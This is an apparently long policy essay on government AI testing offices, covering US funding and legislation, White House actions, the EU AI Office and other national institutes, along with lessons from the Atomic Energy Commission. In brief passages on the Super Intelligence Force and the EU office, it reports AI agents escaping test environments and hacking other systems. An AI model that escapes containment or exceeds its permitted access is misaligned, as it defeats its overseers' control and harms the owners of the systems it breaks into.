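In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, some members of Congress urged the leaders of the House appropriations committee to fund NIST's AI work fully. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give CAISI, NIST's AI centre, more money and support. OpenAI would be among the first companies to face any extra testing, so its request is some evidence that it did not see the tests as a threat. It may also have preferred a single federal tester to separate regulators in each state.

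The matter remains unsettled despite the letters. On 13 May, the House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, $4 million less than the administration requested (Hill Heat, *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science*, 2026). That total covers everything from atomic clocks to fire research, so it is weak evidence about the centre.

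Senate appropriators did not publish their draft until 12 November, McKenzie reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI research at NIST among the work the committee wants to support. A stopgap law is funding the government until 11 December. Some Democrats, who will have more power in January, wanted to focus on ending the war with Iran before agreeing to any final deal, according to the University of Washington. The centre may therefore start 2027 with a budget still based on 2026.

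### The bill to put the centre into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill that would establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had co-led a bipartisan House task force on AI in the previous Congress, and MeriTalk traces the plan to that group's recommendations.

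The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte brought to the committee, would have the centre test AI models but give its director no power to make or enforce rules. Companies could sign voluntary agreements to have their models evaluated, including in classified tests, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or nuclear weapons. The centre would also compare American models with those of foreign adversaries.

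The bill would bar the centre from publishing information from a company without the company's consent, and would bar federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the related activity. This should make companies more willing to cooperate, since they would risk little by showing the centre a dangerous flaw. But a state official who learned of the flaw from the centre could not act on that information. The centre could also choose not to publish its own evaluations, so the bill would not have prevented the lack of published evaluations in 2026.

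Other provisions would protect the centre somewhat better. Its director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy. The secretary of commerce would have three months to appoint a director, though as the pandemic office showed, such a law can't ensure that a good director is chosen or kept on. The secretary could also study whether to move the centre out of NIST.

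The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. The administration had asked for $27 million for the first year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte himself called the amount insufficient but withdrew his amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He said nobody could yet know how much the centre would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, supported a higher figure but didn't want it to endanger the bill.

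Obernolte made a similar proposal on staffing, then withdrew it. The bill lets the centre hire no more than 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules on appointments and pay. It could hire others under the ordinary rules, but the researchers it most needs have offers from AI companies.

The bill would also expire five years after enactment, whereas none of the earlier programmes had a founding law that abolished them on a fixed date. A sunset clause makes a new office easier to accept for members who distrust it, but supporters must later win the argument again, possibly in a year when little has happened to draw attention to the risk.

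The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* presented the bill as a way to both assess security risks and preserve American leadership in AI. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it is enacted first. A similar bill cleared the same committee in September 2024 and expired when that Congress ended.

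Obernolte could also get the centre through Congress as part of a much larger bill. In June, he and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who later sponsored a renewal of the pandemic preparedness act, published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which opens with provisions on the centre. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The volcano bill finally passed Congress as part of a popular package, but this package is far more contentious than the centre itself, so the centre's provisions could stall along with the rest of the bill.

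### Early access, and a withdrawal by force

While Congress debated a voluntary testing centre, the White House found other ways to influence what companies released. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it created no licensing requirement.

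On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the result was a licensing system in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

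A company that has seen the government force a competitor's model off the market will hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" request. By contrast, a licensing law would specify which tests companies must pass and give them a way to appeal. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

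The episode also shows that different parts of the Commerce Department hold the power to test a model and the power to stop its release. The AI centre has testers but no authority over companies, so it can't stop a release even if it finds a danger. Export controls belong to another part of the department, whose main job is trade and whose officials can stop a model without having tested it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

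After reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, Trump invited the heads of the leading companies to the White House on 29 September and asked them for "tremendous self-policing". They signed a voluntary accord. The administration has not said how it will check whether they keep to it.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office among the task force's members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It is meant to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps its lead in AI and Americans benefit, and to consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious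 organisations.

The plan includes a report within 120 days, which would be due around the start of February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. ABC News reported that Trump has also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers.

The task force is not a dedicated office. Its known members all have demanding jobs elsewhere, and it has no published budget. It resembles the old National Space Weather Program in these respects, but its members are much more senior. Their seniority could make it more effective, because a director of national intelligence can get a quick answer from most departments. But the president can dismiss its members at any time, and a task force can stop meeting after it has reported.

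Britain's taskforce was also temporary, but it had money and its own researchers from the start, and ministers made it a standing institute within seven months. As far as anyone outside the government knows, the Super Intelligence Force has neither money nor its own researchers. The American centre has had troubles, but unlike the Force, it is a standing body.

### The European office that can fine companies

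The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 by its own decision, as it had done with HERA, its health emergency authority. But the AI Office had a major law to enforce, the AI Act. The EU was already negotiating the Act when ChatGPT appeared, and the original draft contained little about general-purpose models. Members of the European Parliament pushed to cover them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted, partly because they hoped their own AI companies would catch up with the Americans. In December the negotiators agreed on a compromise, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

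The act requires companies to document their general-purpose models. If a model poses what the act calls systemic risk, its maker must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, because computing power is easy to measure and roughly tracks ability. This test is crude because a newer model can do more with the same amount of computing.

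Those duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to evaluate models, and the Commission has been able to restrict their sale and fine companies. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million.

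The office may soon face its first big test. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report that month. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the office could inspect a finished model but not the experiments that led to it, during which these incidents happened.

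The AI Office is a regulator as well as a research body, so it can demand what the British and American units have to request. Companies may be less candid with it, because a problem they report to a regulator can become evidence against them. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same model.

### Other institutes and their network

Several other governments founded institutes soon after Bletchley. Most put them inside an existing body, which was quick and cheap:

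| Country | Announced or opened | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | A government agency that promotes information technology |
| Singapore | May 2024 | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University |
| South Korea | November 2024 | A state electronics research institute |
| Canada | November 2024 | The federal innovation department, with C$50 million over five years |
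| France | January 2025 | A partnership of existing state bodies |
| India | January 2025 | A network of universities and other partners |
| China | February 2025 | An association of existing research institutions |
| Australia | November 2025 | The federal industry department |

The French and Indian institutes hardly meet the definition of a dedicated office, since they mostly coordinate people who work for other organisations. South Korea's institute has an unusually firm legal basis, because the country's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, provides for it.

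China's association came largely from researchers and policy experts who wanted a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It represents China in AI safety discussions abroad, but it is unclear whether it has any authority to test Chinese companies' models. Chinese regulators test models separately and have focused more on political content than on catastrophic risks.

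The institutes' network began with a statement at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and held its first meeting that November in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China. Members run joint tests, for example of whether a model's safeguards work as well in Japanese or Swahili as in English. They also try to agree on methods, so that a company does not get different answers from different members about the same model.

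In December 2025 the network's members also dropped "safety" from its name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The network has no power over its members and depends on what each is willing to share. Obernolte's bill would let the American centre exchange information and staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries the law treats as foreign adversaries, including China.

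## What the record implies for AI offices

Lessons from the older offices need some care because AI is a product that companies build and sell, unlike earthquakes and asteroids. Nuclear power, which a single US agency both promoted and regulated until 1975, is in some ways a better guide than any natural hazard.

### How AI differs from the older risks

AI companies lobby over the rules and also hold most of the evidence about the danger. Any astronomer with a good telescope can check the orbit NASA has calculated for an asteroid, but outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its maker lets them. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argued that leading AI labs are under pressure to outpace their rivals whatever the consequences for society, and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause.

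A rich industry can also help an office. Drug companies defended biodefence spending because they had contracts, and OpenAI has asked for more money for the American AI centre. It is less clear whether AI companies would continue such support if a test result delayed a major product.

AI also changes faster than governments budget, unlike earthquakes, which change so little that the USGS can order seismometers years ahead. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pointed out that models took only four years to go from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies. The Trump administration sent Congress its fiscal 2027 request in April 2026, almost eighteen months before that fiscal year ends. A dangerous ability that doubled every six months would grow about eightfold in that time.

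AI already causes incidents, though not mass deaths. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, discusses several in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. One involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and others involved the code library RubyGems and an Australian government health portal. The institute warns that such incidents may go unreported even under the EU's rules.

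Incidents like these give an AI office regular work and a way to check its tests against real failures. An office for a once-a-century disaster may wait decades for such a check. Smaller incidents can also serve as practice for larger ones, as the loss of two airliners did for aviation security. But they are weak evidence of how likely a far larger disaster is.

### Whether the probability is low

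Experts disagree about whether AI belongs among low-probability risks at all.

Many AI researchers don't think the probability of an AI catastrophe is low. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them by Katja Grace and colleagues, more than a third gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If the chance were 10%, spread evenly over twenty years, it would be about 2% in any four-year term, more than three times the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption. Most politicians could still expect to leave office before a catastrophe, but researchers who expect very capable systems within a few years may put the near-term figure much higher. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee such systems, so they can't wait until the systems exist to start.

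Others reject the catastrophe framing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor considered the risk that an advanced AI does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions. They called this risk, known as catastrophic misalignment, "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. Their example was the asteroid 2024 YR4, which was always either going to hit the Earth or not. They also argued that numerical estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there is no set of similar past events to count.

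Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well in minor ones, so dangerous behaviour should show up early. They want governments to focus on resilience, including better cyber defences and early warning systems, and prefer several regulators to one. According to a review in Jotwell, a legal journal, they oppose only the more aggressive safety laws, not laws on the harms AI does today.

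One reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, treats biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk. It also argues that some of the pair's predictions about how well AI can forecast and persuade are already out of date or soon will be. If so, their expectation that problems will appear slowly is less reassuring.

The asteroid example is a better argument for a testing office than against one. Astronomers could settle within weeks whether asteroid 2024 YR4 was a threat because governments had already paid for telescopes and orbit calculations. If research can settle whether advanced AI is dangerous, somebody has to do it, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund more of it. They disagree much more with people who fear a catastrophe about restricting models than about studying them.

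### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to promote private nuclear power and to protect the public from it, while continuing to make nuclear weapons. J. Samuel Walker, the official historian of the agency that later took over the regulation, wrote in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2000) that these duties were in many respects "inseparable and incompatible". Officials hurried partly because they feared losing a "nuclear power race" to the Soviet Union, much as American officials now worry about China.

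The conflict soon affected safety decisions. In 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced type of reactor within thirty miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there, but the AEC granted the construction permit. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested a small model of the emergency system meant to flood an overheating reactor with water. About 90% of the water ran out through the simulated pipe break without reaching the core. The model's core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail.

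Still, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and it was asking President Nixon to support a new type of reactor, to which it had already diverted money from safety research. When the results came out, Walker writes, the AEC's haste to contain the issue made its critics more believable.

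The money also reflected the AEC's priorities. These figures come from the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill to break up the agency:

| Fiscal year | Spending on regulation | Share of spending on regulation and civilian reactor development | Nuclear plants running, under construction or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | $9 million | 3.8% | 104 |
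| 1972 | $27 million | 9.4% | 177 |
| 1974 | $54 million | 14.0% | 247 |

The committee called the regulators "weak and undernourished", although by its own figures spending on regulation grew sixfold in five years while the number of plants rose less than two and a half times. The regulators' lack of their own safety researchers was a more serious weakness than their funding. The development side of the AEC managed the research, and outside contractors carried it out, mostly in AEC laboratories.

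The administration's original bill would have kept the regulatory division as it was and renamed the agency the Nuclear Energy Commission. The Senate committee added Senate confirmation for the commissioners, a requirement that both parties be represented, an independent research office, and a duty to report abnormal events promptly to Congress and the public. The final law kept the main changes. President Ford signed it on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Another new agency took over developing energy technology.

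Separation did not prevent a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania from partly melting down in 1979, four years after the NRC opened. Some supporters of nuclear power complain instead that separation led to too much caution. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, notes that many observers see the end of the AEC as a turning point for the industry. An agency responsible only for safety takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for cheap electricity, so it has a reason to be too cautious. But costs were also rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly, so it is hard to say how much the split held nuclear power back.

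AI offices have a milder form of the AEC's conflict of interest. The US Commerce Department promotes American AI and also houses the centre that tests it, and the British institute belongs to a department that wants the AI industry to grow. Neither the centre nor the institute licenses anything, so the conflict can do less harm than it did at the AEC. It could still affect what they publish, and the American centre stopped publishing its safety reports in 2026. If Congress gave the centre power over AI releases, the argument for moving it out of the department would be much stronger.

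### A law or an executive decision

Ministers and presidents can open an office within months and change its work as the technology changes. Britain's institute began this way and survived a change of government. A law takes longer to pass, and the details written into it can soon go out of date. The EU's AI Act and a draft American bill that circulated in October 2026 both use a threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations to identify the most powerful models. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the leading models now take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. A law can stay current by letting officials update the number, as the EU's does.

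Carpenter and Lewis estimate that a law cuts an office's risk of ending by about two-thirds. If the yearly risk were 9% without a law and 3% with one, the chance of lasting ten years would rise from 39% to 74%. The true benefit is probably smaller, because an office that can get a law through Congress already has supporters there.

The NRC, which has a founding law, survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. But in the autumn of 2025 its appropriation lapsed, and it suspended normal operations while continuing critical safety work, according to a notice at the top of the web page for Wellock and Boyle's history. The White House pandemic office also had a founding law, but it lost its whole staff. A law for the American AI centre would therefore be useful mainly if it gave the centre its own budget, director and staff.

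### Where to put the office

NIST, the standards laboratory, is a natural host for testing because it neither regulates AI companies nor gathers intelligence, and its scientists traditionally publish their methods. But its influence is weak because it can't order larger agencies to do anything, even in the earthquake programme it leads.

An intelligence agency would know more about what foreign attackers are trying to do. It could also judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon was accurate without revealing the answer, and it would probably get money more easily. But secrecy would make it harder for other scientists to find mistakes in the tests, and foreign institutes might share less. The commission on electromagnetic pulses said it lost most of its term waiting for the Pentagon.

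A White House office can summon every department and reach the president quickly, which is valuable in an emergency. But a new president can easily leave such an office empty, as happened with the pandemic office. Testing needs computers, laboratories and people who stay for years.

The earlier cases suggest keeping the testers in an agency and giving them a direct route to the White House. Jay Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law would do roughly that, but it doesn't settle whether the centre should stay in NIST.

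### Testing, and the power to stop a model

An office that only tests models may hear about flaws that companies would hide from a regulator, but it can't make them act on its results. If Kolt is right that AI companies don't bear all the harm they cause, they will sometimes release models that a government acting for everyone would hold back.

Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026 and went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how quickly companies can use AI to build its successors, and government control over the pace of the most advanced work. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.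 Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the voluntary accord companies signed at the White House in September recommended similar steps.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports parts of the plan but calls Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

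In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue against giving governments the power to block model releases. They argue that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones, so holding back a release gains little time. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict downloadable models as well, and its powers would keep growing. They point to the 1990s, when the US government tried to limit strong encryption because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

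The argument is weaker against short delays. The two authors acknowledge that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. A month may be enough to fix the worst flaws in widely used software, though it is far too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine. They also admit that their alternative, resilience, is politically difficult because it requires legislation, spending and cooperation across many agencies, which the federal government is bad at. The long history of underfunded preparedness supports them on that point.

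The AEC's experience is relevant to when a government should intervene in AI development. The AEC issued separate permits to build a reactor and licences to run it, and it often granted the building permit before the company had settled the design. This kept projects moving, but a company could spend heavily before anyone had answered the difficult safety questions. A government that tests only finished AI models is in a similar position, because the company has already paid for the training and wants to sell. Intervening during training would avoid some of the pressure to approve the model, but officials would have to act before anyone knew what it could do.

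### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI "czar", had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Amodei had faced the accusation before and mentioned it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September.

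The charge has an economic basis. If the required tests cost every company $5 million a year, they would take 0.025% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales, but 25% at one with $20 million. The large company might welcome such a rule even if it disliked the tests.

Much therefore depends on which companies the law covers. Sacks complained that the draft bill's threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. But in an October post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he also said that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". A higher threshold that officials could adjust would meet much of his objection. Sacks also has a financial interest, since venture capitalists make money from start-ups.

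In September, Sacks also asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). One answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that don't.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm a product causes, than on a system of approvals (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Europe's stricter liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary harms, but it works less well for catastrophes. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses.

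Some people who want regulation are wary of Amodei's part in designing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah took a similar view in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026). A company's motives are a reason for Congress to get technical advice from people the company doesn't pay, though they don't settle whether its proposal is good.

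That advice may be scarce. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that on 5 November the Chamber of Progress, a group partly funded by technology companies, called on the incoming Congress to set such standards. The group hoped that Democrats would pay more attention to protecting consumers and giving people access to the benefits of technology. Terry (2026), in the conservative magazine *National Review*, wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. The AEC's regulators depended on researchers they did not control. A testing office with its own experts would give Congress another source of advice.

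### One task or many

AI offices can't exactly copy the countable target that helped the asteroid programme, because the number of large asteroids hardly changes, while companies keep releasing new models and old tests become too easy. An office could instead report what share of leading models it tested before release, how many of its findings it published and how many serious flaws the makers fixed. These figures would measure the office's work rather than the remaining danger, and it could improve them by running shallow tests, so outside reviewers would need to check the tests' quality.

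A narrow remit can also leave out what people care about. In the 1960s the AEC refused to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers, because the law gave it authority only over radiation. The courts agreed with the AEC, but Walker thinks the dispute helped turn environmentalists against nuclear power. Congress later gave the AEC authority over the problem.

Britain's AI institute has accepted a similar risk by leaving bias and freedom of speech to others. This is probably sensible for an institute with about a hundred technical staff, provided another part of government covers those subjects. Too narrow a list of catastrophes is also dangerous, as Britain found when it prepared for an influenza pandemic and then faced a coronavirus. An office could start with a few tests it can do well and keep a small team looking for dangers not on its list.

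### Safety or security

Calling AI a security problem can protect an office from politicians who dislike the word "safety". Biodefence shows that the security argument can bring in a lot of money but can also distort what officials buy. An AI office that focuses mainly on enemies may neglect accidents that well-meaning domestic companies cause.

The two institutes seem to have changed less so far than their new names suggest, since both continued much of their earlier work after dropping "safety". An office's budget, list of tests and published results are better evidence of what it does than its name. If tests for loss of control disappeared from the list, that would matter far more than any new name.

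### How long the new offices might last

The British and American institutes are three years old. In Carpenter and Lewis's data, an agency's yearly risk of being terminated peaked about five years after its founding, or later by some estimates. The American centre would turn five in late 2028, just before the next president takes office, so its supporters have a reason to seek a law and a larger budget before then. But the data end in 1997, so they are only a rough guide to the centre's prospects. They are an even weaker guide to the British institute or the EU's AI Office because they cover only American agencies.

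The statistics would also miss much of what has happened to the American centre. Neither change of name would count as an ending by itself, nor would the loss of its directors or the halt in publication. If Congress passed Obernolte's bill and the five-year limit later expired, that would count as an ending even if officials moved every tester to another agency and the work continued.
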